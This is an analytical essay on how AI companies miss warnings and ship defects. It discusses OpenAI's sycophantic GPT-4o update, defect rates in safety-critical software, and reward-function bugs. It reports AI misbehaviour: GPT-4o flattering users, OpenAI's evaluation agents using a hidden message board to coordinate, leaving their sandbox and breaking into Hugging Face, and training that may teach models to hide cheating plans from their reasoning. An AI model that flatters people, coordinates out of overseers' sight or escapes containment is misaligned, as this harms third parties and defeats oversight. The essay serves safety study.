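A group can make a biased decision even if none of its members is biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes hypothetical scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Most think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows. The same thing can happen whenever any one member can act for the whole group.

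Suppose five AI companies are each considering whether to release the same kind of model, and each will release it if it estimates the chance of a serious incident at below 5%. The true chance is 8%, and the companies estimate 4%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 12%. Their estimates are right on average, and four of the five hold back, but the company that estimated 4% goes ahead, so the public gets the model anyway.

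The problem grows with the number of companies. The table assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

| Companies | Average lowest estimate | Chance that at least one releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 29% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 58% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 82% |

The risk here comes from errors in the five companies' estimates. None of them is trying to beat another, and the risk would be the same if they were all charities. If they shared their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a release would fall from 58% to about 1%, because most of the errors would cancel out. Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to the group in this way, through discussion, a vote, or each member asking why nobody else has acted yet.

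Giving every company a veto would cause the opposite problem. If the true risk were 2%, which is acceptable by the companies' own standard, there would still be a 58% chance that at least one of the five overestimated the risk enough to block the release. Sharing estimates helps less if the companies rely on the same flawed test, because they will all make the same mistake.

The curse can arise inside a single company if a team can choose who reviews its work. If only one of five possible reviewers has to sign off, a team that keeps asking will usually get the most optimistic answer.

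### OpenAI's sycophancy release

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so this was an implementation failure.

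OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to release a sycophantic model update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

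When the company was deciding whether to launch, its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not call it sycophancy and were more worried about tone and style. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the model because of the good test and trial results, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

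A model that flatters people will do well in a trial that measures whether people like it, so the favourable results were compatible with what the testers had seen. Neither of the two favourable measures could detect the fault that the testers had partly noticed, so having both was hardly better than having one. The Challenger engineers similarly had a worry that they could not prove with the data they had brought.

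Other parts of the comparison don't hold. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the company had not seen the same fault several times and grown used to it, so this is poor evidence of normalisation. Structural secrecy fits somewhat better, because some people in the company knew how to study sycophancy but that knowledge had not reached the people who approved launches. Incentives may also have contributed, since a model that users like is good for business, and a manager who wants to launch will believe favourable data more easily than a tester's hunch.

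Hindsight can also make the decision look worse than it was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and it does not say whether testers had felt that something was slightly off about those too. Their doubts about this update were weak evidence of a problem if they had raised similar doubts about all the others, but managers should have given them a lot of weight if testers had never raised any before.

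By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the metrics look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. The promise commits managers to a response before they know which launch they will have to delay.

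### The missed warnings at OpenAI in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 came after several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report describe what its staff saw and decided:

| Date | What staff saw | What they decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
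| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using the message board | They advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After a shared server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took the server offline and began fixing the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | The fixes were in place | Cyber evaluations resumed |
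| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity | They began stopping the evaluation, and a day later connected it to Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the on-call staff had let the evaluation continue. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible until a week after the breach.

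On 5 July, the leaders of the response did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered. The on-call staff had seen the board eight days earlier, and a team had seen it in May. This is the clearest example of structural secrecy in the two OpenAI cases. The leaders repaired the server, which was reasonable given what they knew, and then restarted the evaluations with agents that had already learned to work together.

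The way OpenAI categorised its problems may have made this worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. A security team looks for the weakness that let an intruder in and closes it, whereas a team that studies model behaviour would have been more likely to ask why the agents tried to get out and whether they would try again. In the technical report, OpenAI accepts that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and promises to specify which teams must take part in a response.

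Normalisation may explain the decision of 27 June, but the evidence is thin. California's complaint mentions more than 80 losses of control. If many of them came before June and ended harmlessly, the on-call staff could easily have learned to regard an agent in the wrong place as a nuisance. But nobody outside the company knows when the incidents happened or what the staff were thinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

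Schedule pressure is another possible explanation. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives dismissed the warnings, telling them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. If so, the executives heard the warning and put the release date first, which suggests competition or incentives more than mistaken belief. Both explanations can be true, because the executives who received the emails may not have been the people who handled the alerts.

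AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say staff were raising security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. A company that has heard such warnings for years without a disaster may start to discount them. But these people spoke after the incident, and employees at many companies could probably say something similar.

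### How much of this is hindsight?

Once people know how an event turned out, its warning signs look more obvious than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told different groups that it had ended in different ways, and asked them how likely each outcome had been. People tended to rate the ending they had been told as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

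The same caution applies to the alert of 27 June. Suppose a company's security staff receive 1,000 harmless alerts a year and two that come before a serious incident. If 100 of the harmless alerts look as worrying as the two real ones, staff who stop work for every worrying alert will stop 102 times, 100 of them unnecessarily. After an incident, an investigator sees the one alert that mattered and wonders how anyone could have missed it.

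The staff may still have been right to stop, because a pause can be justified even when 98% of alerts are false. If each stop costs $20,000, all 102 cost about $2 million, which is worth paying if they prevent two incidents that would each do more than $1 million of damage.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, can see how a company might fail to notice that a tiny share of its agents had started leaving each other messages. That is a fair defence of anyone who overlooked the first traces in May, but a weaker one for 27 June, because by then responders had investigated the alert and found the message board. OpenAI has not published the relevant figure, which is how often it had found agents doing this and nothing bad had followed.

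The staff could also have known that such agents were dangerous. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already suggested that the leading models could carry out an attack like this one. Barry wrote after the attack, but hindsight can't have changed the benchmark scores, which came before it. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

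OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for alerts reverses the burden of proof by expecting responders to pause the work unless they can conclusively show that a serious alert is false. In June, the evaluation seems to have continued unless someone could show a reason to stop it. Thiokol's engineers likewise felt, on the evening before Challenger's launch, that they had to prove the shuttle unsafe. The new rule will cause many unnecessary pauses, and it will work only if managers don't start treating "conclusively" as a formality.

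### Whether a careful organisation can avoid accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better organisations could prevent every serious accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that occasional disasters are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one fault leads to the next before anyone can step in. His leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

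Perrow also saw a dilemma in managing such systems. People on the spot need freedom to deal with the surprises that complexity causes, but tight coupling leaves no time to improvise and so requires strict central control. An organisation can't fully provide both that freedom and that control.

Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with few serious accidents, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that a carrier could switch between the two styles of management that Perrow thought incompatible. The Navy kept its formal ranks, but even the most junior person on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations if they saw a danger. The psychologist Karl Weick and colleagues later retold how a sailor on the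 carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until someone found the tool, and then formally commended the sailor.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the Berkeley view to fit that history better, because there had been no accidental nuclear war. Instead he found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota saw an intruder, probably a bear, climbing a fence. He shot at it and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. A wiring error at a Wisconsin airfield turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

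Sagan's findings are a good reason to distrust a clean record, but they don't show that good organisation is useless, since the officer did stop the planes. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it doesn't predict how often accidents should occur. The weakness of the Berkeley research is that the researchers picked organisations that had already succeeded. Those organisations also had decades to learn how to run equipment that changed slowly, whereas an AI company may replace its most capable model several times a year.

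OpenAI's incident fits Perrow's account of complexity quite well. Separate evaluations interacted through a shared server in a way its engineers had not planned. But the incident was not tightly coupled at first. The company had two weeks between the decision of 27 June and the break-in, plenty of time to stop an evaluation. An organisation run like an aircraft carrier would probably have stopped it. That time may shrink as agents become faster and more capable, and Perrow's pessimism would then apply more strongly.

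Copying a carrier's habits may not reproduce its results. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from earlier technological disasters to AI, warns companies against treating a safety culture as a component they can install. Culture affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate. A company can give every engineer a button that stops a training run, but the button will make little difference if they think only a troublemaker would press it. *Unsafe at any AUC* also notes that high-reliability organisations spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who is accountable for each decision, which avoids free-riding.

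Hardly any research measures whether AI companies have such a culture. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies Vaughan's ideas to them at length, but it is conceptual and acknowledges that historical cases cannot establish that the same process is happening in AI. It cites former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, whose public accounts of the companies they left include descriptions of standards eroding as one release after another went well. These accounts are useful but not representative, because people who resign over safety are more likely than their colleagues to think that standards have fallen.

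*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* also proposes a test in which researchers would code each revision of the companies' safety frameworks by how the rules changed. If deviance is becoming normal, the language should grow more permissive, and if the companies are learning, they should clarify or strengthen their thresholds. But competition would also make the language more permissive. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, for example, a coder would have recorded a looser rule without finding any bias. The proposal to compare revisions with the dates of competitive events would help, but researchers would probably also need internal records of what staff believed.

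Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, largely from public documents and reporting. Only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey. Outside ratings like these can show which companies publish good policies, but not whether an on-call engineer would feel able to stop an expensive evaluation.

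A survey of employees would come closer. AIWI, a group that supports whistle-blowers in AI, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to describe anonymously how their companies manage risk, and plans to publish a report. It says it will not compare or rank the companies. That may make employees more willing to answer honestly, but readers will not learn which companies have the problem. If Vaughan is right about how normalisation works, the employees most affected by it will also report that everything is fine.

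## How many errors remain in finished software

Programmers would still make mistakes even if their company resolved its conflicts of interest, ignored its rivals and judged its own work accurately. Checking catches most of these mistakes before release. Published counts of the remaining errors differ by a factor of several thousand, partly because some teams take far more care than others and partly because the counts measure different things.

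### Mistakes, defects and failures

A mistake is something a person does, a defect is the fault it leaves in the code, configuration or data, and a failure is the resulting wrong behaviour when the system runs. In the invented payments example, the mistake was dropping a line of code, the defect was the missing approval step, and the failure was the payment of the forged invoice. Programmers often call defects "bugs" or "errors".

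One mistake can leave several defects. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) describes a rounding error in software for crew training that stopped the space shuttle's robot arm. The programmers searched the rest of the code for the same calculation and found it in eight places. It was harmless in seven, but the eighth was in code that helped to point the main antenna, where the error could have cut communications with the ground at a critical time.

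A defect may also never cause a failure. The space shuttle made its first flight in April 1981 with a software defect that could freeze all four of its main computers. This could happen only if all three main engines failed, the third between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second. The next crew exposed the defect that September, when the screens froze during a practice emergency landing in a simulator. Orr, who had helped to verify the software, describes the incident in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015).

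### Defects per thousand lines

Defect density is the number of known defects per thousand lines of code, though both counts are less reliable than they look. A program of 20,000 lines with 30 known defects has a density of 1.5.

Some organisations count every line, while others leave out blank lines and the comments that programmers write for each other. If 5,000 of the 20,000 lines are blank or comments, leaving them out raises the density from 1.5 to 2.

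The programming language also affects the number of defects per line. In *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, Jones complains that counting lines penalises high-level languages, which do more per line. Suppose a task takes 3,000 lines in one language, with six defects, and 1,000 lines in another, with four. The shorter program has fewer defects but twice the density. *Software Quality Metrics* (Jones, 2012) recommends instead measuring size in function points, which are based on what the software does for its users.

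Agreeing on what counts as a defect is even harder. Many published defect densities come from Coverity, whose static analysis tool checks source code without running it and flags suspicious patterns, such as a program that never releases memory it has finished with. Coverity's *Scan Report on Open Source Software* counts only the defects that the tool finds. The payments assistant could get a perfect score, because nothing in the code would indicate that card payments needed approval.

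The number of defects found in the same software also rises when the analysis tool improves. The new analysis engine Coverity introduced for its 2011 scans found more defects in any code under test, according to Silicon UK's *Open Source Code Is As Good As Proprietary, Says Coverity*.

Overall defect density can also mislead a buyer who cares mainly about security, because different kinds of defect can give opposite rankings. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015) reports a lower overall density for open-source software than for commercial software. But among Java projects with at least one flaw from a standard list of serious web security weaknesses, the open-source ones had 8.61 such flaws per 100,000 lines and the commercial ones 0.56.

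Neither figure includes undiscovered defects, so a program that no one has ever tested has a known defect density of zero. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, contained the serious Heartbleed flaw for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014, even though its code was public. Tim Hudson, a co-founder of the project, told Synopsys that reviewing a large body of code is not particularly exciting and attracts few volunteers. His team used Coverity's tool to look for similar flaws after its makers updated it.

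One way to estimate the number of hidden defects is to have two teams search the same code separately. Suppose one team finds 40 defects, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If its 30 defects are also 30% of all the defects, the total is about 100. Together the teams found 58 different defects, so about 42 are still hidden. This estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy defects and miss the hard ones.

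### The share removed before release

Defect removal efficiency is the percentage of defects that developers find and repair before release. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, takes the total number of defects to be those the developers found plus those customers report in the first 90 days after release. If the developers found 90 and customers report 10, the efficiency is 90%.

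The cut-off date affects the result. Suppose customers report five defects in the first month, five more by day 90, and another twenty over the next five years. The efficiency is 95% after one month, 90% after 90 days and 75% after five years. The International Software Benchmark Standards Group stops counting after 30 days, so its figures are higher than Jones's.

Jones estimates that American developers remove an average of about 85% of defects before release, based on more than 13,000 projects, and that the best remove about 99%. Besides coding errors, Jones counts mistakes in requirements, designs and user manuals, along with "bad fixes", which are new defects introduced while repairing old ones. Developers removed 95% of coding defects but only 77% of those in requirements, so coding defects made up only about an eighth of the defects that reached customers. A mistake in the requirements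 can be a theory failure, because the programmers may then build the wrong thing correctly.

Most kinds of test find fewer than half of the defects present. By Jones's averages, testing each piece of a program separately finds 38% of them, testing its functions 40%, rerunning old tests after a change 35%, and testing the whole system 42%. Suppose a program starts with 5,000 defects and 7% of repairs add a new one. A stage that finds a share *r* of the defects then leaves 1 − 0.93*r* of them, so after all four stages the number remaining is

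5,000 × 0.647 × 0.628 × 0.675 × 0.609 ≈ 835.

Jones's table for the same case gives 613, because it mostly subtracts the bad fixes when it should add them. The correction makes little difference to the main lesson, which is that inspecting code before testing it leaves far fewer defects. Formal code inspection, in which colleagues go through the code together by a set procedure, finds 85% of defects on average. One inspection before the four tests would reduce the number of remaining defects from 835 to about 175.

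This calculation is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that every stage finds the same share of the remaining defects. A defect that remains after three tests is likely to be hard to find. Jones's figures are also averages from a consultant who assesses software quality for a living, and the article doesn't include the project data behind them.

### What people have measured

The highest commonly quoted rate is an industry average of about 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of delivered code, from Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*. It is a rule of thumb for code that mixes good and bad techniques, and is quoted here second-hand from *Bugs per lines of code* (2007), a software tester's blog post. The post also quotes figures for Microsoft's applications, which McConnell took from a 1992 source: 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines during in-house testing and 0.5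 after release. Those figures imply that Microsoft removed 95% to 98% of the defects it knew about, which fits Jones's average for code.

Coverity (2014) reported densities much lower than McConnell's range: 0.59 for open-source programs written in C and C++, and 0.72 for commercial ones. It called 1.0 the accepted standard for good quality. Coverity's tool detects only some kinds of defect, and the projects it scanned had been using its results to fix them, so the gap doesn't mean that software had become thirty times better.

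For the following year, Synopsys gave densities of 0.61 and 0.76, with a margin of 0.09 either way, and claimed that both kinds of software had improved, from 0.66 and 0.77. Those changes are smaller than the margin, so they are weak evidence of improvement. The figures for the earlier year differ from Coverity's 0.59 and 0.72 because Synopsys included two more programming languages.

The space shuttle's flight software has the lowest error rate. Fishman reported in 1996 that its last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one error apiece, and that a commercial program of similar complexity would have 5,000. Fishman called the software "bug-free". *Learning from the Past to Face the Risks of Today*, in Communications of the ACM, calls such claims a myth but says the software is better than most. Some errors appeared in flight, but none destroyed a shuttle.

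Orr's figures show how many errors a count can miss. At the time of the Challenger accident in January 1986, the flight software still contained more than 300 errors that the team would find over the next 25 years. The program had 420,000 lines, so that is about 0.7 errors per thousand lines, or 300 times Fishman's rate.

The team did improve a great deal in between, and Fishman credits it with cutting its error rate by 90% in ten years. But a new version always has few known errors, because nobody has had much time to find them. Fishman's figure may also cover only the errors that each version introduced. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) reports that a typical version added or changed about 45,000 lines. One error in 45,000 lines is a density of 0.02 per thousand lines, still extremely good but ten times the figure usually quoted.

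| Source and date of the figures | Software | What they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McConnell, quoted in *Bugs per lines of code* (2007) | Typical industry code | Errors in delivered code, as a rule of thumb | 15–50 per 1,000 lines |
| McConnell, quoted in the same post, from a 1992 source | Microsoft applications | Defects in released products | 0.5 per 1,000 lines |
| Jones, 2011 | More than 13,000 projects | Share of all defects removed before release, judged 90 days afterwards | 85% on average, about 99% at best |
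| Coverity, 2011, reported by Silicon UK | 37 million open-source and 300 million commercial lines | Defects the tool found | 0.45 and 0.64 per 1,000 lines |
| Coverity, 2013 | Open-source and commercial C and C++ programs | Defects the tool found | 0.59 and 0.72 per 1,000 lines |
| Synopsys, 2014 | 500 million open-source and 9.1 billion commercial lines | Defects the tool found | 0.61 and 0.76 per 1,000 lines |
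| Orr, for January 1986 | Space shuttle flight software | Errors present then that the team found over the next 25 years | More than 300, or about 0.7 per 1,000 lines |
| Fishman, 1996 | Last three versions of the shuttle software | Errors known at the time | One per version, or about 0.002 per 1,000 lines |

The rows don't form a single scale, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking the organisations. They are more useful as a range of plausible values. A company that has never measured its own code has little reason to assume it is near the low end of that range.

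### What the lowest rates cost

About 275 people supported the shuttle software, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). They also maintained 1.4 million lines of code for building, testing and simulating the flight software. This code needed the same quality as the flight software because a faulty test program can hide errors. An earlier Council review put the cost of development and assurance at roughly $100 million a year in the early 1990s. With one new version a year, that comes to about $2,200 per line added or changed.

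Much of the money spent on the shuttle's software paid for work other than programming. Before the team changed 6,366 lines so that the shuttle could navigate by satellite, it wrote 2,500 pages of specifications. The people who checked the code had a different boss from the people who wrote it, and the two groups competed to find errors first. They found 85% of errors before formal testing began and 99.9% before delivery to NASA, according to Fishman. When an error got through, the team fixed it and also changed the part of its process that had missed it.

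From 1988, NASA also paid a separate contractor to check the shuttle's software. Nine errors of the most severe kind had flown before then. Zelkowitz and Rus found only one from the following decade, in code that never ran. The contractor was responsible for only part of the improvement, since the developers were also getting better and the later versions had been in use for less time. But the contract cost only about 3% of the software budget. NASA planned to end it in 1992 because managers thought it reduced risk too little to justify the cost, but changed its mind after the National Research Council objected.

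At the shuttle's rates, a 50,000-line component would need about 30 people and $12 million a year in early-1990s money. A leading AI company could afford that for its most important safeguards. The pace would be harder to accept, because one version of the shuttle software took up to 28 months to build.

### A safety component of 50,000 lines

The defect density of ordinary software can be a problem for a safeguard. Suppose, for illustration, that the component that keeps an AI system inside its sandbox has 50,000 lines of code and one defect per thousand lines, which gives 50 expected defects. Most of these are minor, such as a misspelt log message, but if 2% disable the safety function, the expected number of disabling defects is 50 × 0.02 = 1.

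If the average is one defect and defects occur independently, the chance of having none is *e*⁻¹ (where *e* ≈ 2.718), or about 37%, so the chance of having at least one is about 63%. The table repeats the calculation for other defect densities.

| Defects per 1,000 lines | Expected defects | Expected disabling defects | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 750 | 15 | Over 99.9% |
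| 1 | 50 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

Making the component smaller helps as much as writing better code. If the designers could do the same job in 5,000 lines, the chance would fall from 63% to 10%, even if the programmers' work didn't improve.

The 2% is an assumption with a rough precedent. A 1986 analysis found that about one in fifty error reports for the shuttle's launch and landing software described something that could have killed the crew. The share could easily be higher in a component that only enforces safety. If the share were 10%, the expected number of disabling defects would be 5 and the chance of at least one would be over 99%.

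Real defects are not independent. A programmer who misunderstands the specification may repeat the mistake throughout the component. If disabling defects always came in groups of five, an average of one defect per component would mean an average of 0.2 groups, and the chance of a component having any would fall to 18%. But each affected component would have at least five, so repairing the first would not make it safe.

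Shared defects also undermine backups. Suppose a company installs two safety components, each with a 63% chance of a disabling defect. The chance that both are faulty is 40% if separate teams write them and their defects are independent, but 63% if the second is a copy of the first. The shuttle's four main computers ran identical software, so they protected the crew against a broken computer but not against a defect in the program. NASA therefore installed a fifth computer with software from a different contractor.

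Testing also changes the 2%. A team that concentrates on the safety function will remove the disabling defects sooner than the harmless ones, which lowers the share. But a safeguard often matters only in unusual circumstances, which ordinary tests tend to miss. The National Research Council's earlier review cites a study of shuttle software errors that found rare conditions were the leading cause of problems late in testing. The study estimated that handling such conditions better from the start could have prevented more than two-thirds of the most severe failures.

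The chance of an accident caused by a disabling defect is lower than the 63% chance that the defect exists. An accident also requires the AI system to do something the safeguard should have stopped, under conditions in which the defect matters, and every other safeguard to fail to stop it.

### Code that AI writes

The rates in the table of measurements come from 2014 or earlier, when people wrote the code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so they can't assume these rates hold for their current software. AI may change how many defects go into each line and how many of them the checks remove, and it also changes how much code there is to check.

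The amount of code can matter more than its quality. Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines a month with 20 defects per thousand lines, and inspects all of them, removing 85% of the defects. That leaves 30 of the original 200. The team then adopts an AI system that writes 50,000 lines a month with half as many defects per line, but the reviewers can still inspect only 10,000 lines a month. Inspection reduces the defects in those lines from 100 to 15, while the other 40,000 lines keep all 400 of theirs. The team now releases 415 defects a month instead of 30, and the defect density rises from 3 to 8.3 per thousand lines.

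AI could review the code as well as write it, but the reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. If the reviewer found 85% of the 500 defects in all 50,000 lines, 75 would remain, at half the original density. If a fifth of the defects came from a misreading that both models share, the reviewer would miss those 100 and find 85% of the other 400, leaving 160.

A company would have to run a controlled comparison to find out which of these cases it was in. It could give the same tasks at random to programmers with and without AI, and have reviewers look for defects without knowing which version they were reading. It should count defects per task, because counting them per line would make an AI look twice as good if it used twice as many lines for the same job and left the same number of defects. It should also count security flaws separately and record how many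 hours the reviewers spent. Comparing the AI-written and human-written parts of an existing product is much less informative, because engineers may have kept the hardest tasks for themselves.

### Why recorded vulnerabilities can surge

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. The number of newly recorded vulnerabilities surged in 2026. A yearly count includes whatever people found and reported that year, even if a programmer made the mistake ten years earlier, so the surge does not necessarily mean that software became worse.

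Suppose a widely used program contains 1,000 vulnerabilities. Researchers find 2% of them, or 20, in one year. The next year, better tools let them find 30% of the remaining 980, or 294. The yearly count has risen almost fifteenfold, although nobody has added a flaw to the program. To infer a change in defect density from these counts, we would also need to know how much code the researchers searched and how thoroughly.

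Similarly, developers using Coverity's scanning service fixed nearly 152,000 defects in 2014, compared with about 88,000 from 2006 to 2013 combined. The measured defect density of open-source code did not rise in 2014. The service had taken on many more projects, and their developers were working through the defects it found.

A search tool can easily find flaws faster than people can fix them. It can examine thousands of programs at once, but for each flaw it reports, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. If a tool finds 500 flaws a month in a product whose maintainers can repair 100, the backlog reaches 4,800 after a year. At Jones's rate of 7%, the year's 1,200 repairs would also add 84 new defects.

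Synopsys acknowledges that a first scan can overwhelm a team with thousands of defects. It advises teams to stop adding new defects and then work through the old ones, starting with the most critical. But many known defects remain unfixed. In 2013, developers of Java projects fixed only 13% of the resource leaks that Coverity's tool found, compared with 46% for C and C++ projects.

A backlog of unrepaired defects is sometimes sensible. The shuttle team left harmless defects alone until it had another reason to change that part of the code, because every change could introduce something worse. Some proposed changes waited more than nine years. This policy suits software that only its owners can reach, but it is riskier for a product on the internet, where attackers can use the same search tools as the maintainers and may find the same flaws before a repair is ready.

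### Harmless defects and learned behaviour

In a defect count, a typing error in a comment counts the same as a missing approval step unless somebody also rates their severity. Between 1988 and 1999, the shuttle's independent checkers raised 777 issues. Of these, 79% fell into the two mildest classes and had no effect that the crew would notice, while only 3% fell into the two most serious. Some turned out not to be defects. A company could therefore halve its defect density by correcting trivial faults without making its safeguards any more reliable.

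Communications of the ACM points out that astronauts or Mission Control could usually take over when the shuttle's software went wrong in orbit, and warns designers of fully autonomous systems to take note. An AI system may lack this protection, which would make the same number of defects more dangerous.

Defect density also can't measure flaws in most of an AI model's behaviour, because programmers don't write that behaviour as code. Training sets billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can inspect them line by line for a missing step. A search for coding errors might have found nothing wrong with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example. Defect density still applies to the sandbox, the monitoring software and the code that trains the model, where one wrong line can affect everything the model learns.

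## Errors in training and test systems at AI companies

Programmers find many defects in ordinary software because the program crashes or does something visibly wrong. A defect in the code that trains an AI model often has neither effect. The training run finishes, the model gets better at its tasks, and nobody learns of the mistake unless they look for it.

Errors in a reward function can go unnoticed partly because the training process accepts any number the function returns. Suppose a company trains a model on coding tasks, and the model solves 60% of the tasks that work properly. In 5% of the tasks, the file of tests is missing, so every answer passes. The model's average score is then 0.95 × 60% + 5% = 62%. An engineer watching the scores would see a slightly higher score and no sign of a fault.

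Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, points out that training can also hide the signs of a defect. Suppose a broken tool gives the model blank files in some tasks. The model scores poorly on those tasks at first, which might lead someone to investigate. But the model may learn to guess what the files contained, and if enough guesses are right, its scores recover even though the tool is still broken and the model has learned to make things up.

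In 2019, OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people liked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a coding error that made it do the opposite. Training was supposed to maximise *r* − *βD*, where *r* is the predicted human rating, *D* measures how far the model has drifted from its original way of writing, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. A change to the code reversed the sign of this whole expression. That would normally have produced gibberish, which is easy to spot, because the model would have been rewarded for drifting. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty within the expression, so the model in effect maximised −*r* − *βD* and wrote fluent text that people would rate as low as possible.

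The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so with the sign wrong, the model soon wrote nothing else. The mistake was obvious to anyone who read the output, but the researchers were asleep during the run and discovered it only afterwards. If the sign had been wrong in only one task out of fifty, they might never have noticed.

The toolkits that engineers use to build models also contain silent defects, which give wrong results without a crash or an error message. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,168 closed reports of problems with Keras, a widely used toolkit, and found 77 reproducible silent defects. That is about 7% of the reports, but it is weak evidence of how common silent defects are, because users report only the problems they notice.

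### How Anthropic scored the chain of thought by accident

Developers can easily break the rule against scoring the chain of thought without noticing, even at Anthropic, which works hard to follow it. Suppose a model writes down a plan to cheat in 100 of every 10,000 attempts early in training and in 10 of every 10,000 later. If the reward function received the chain of thought, the engineers can't tell whether the model is cheating less or has only stopped writing down its plans.

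Anthropic (2025) disclosed in a report on the risk of sabotage by its models that the training of Claude Opus 4 had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. The company had no strict policy against this kind of training pressure at the time, though it had moved away from it in newer models. That December, Anthropic (2025) added a note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's tests and risks, to clarify that the company had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

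The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reported that a technical error had let the reward depend on the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected episodes came disproportionately from late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The error may have had a larger effect than its frequency suggests, because reasoning about misuse is more likely than most to contain something a grader would mark down, and there was little later training to undo the effect.

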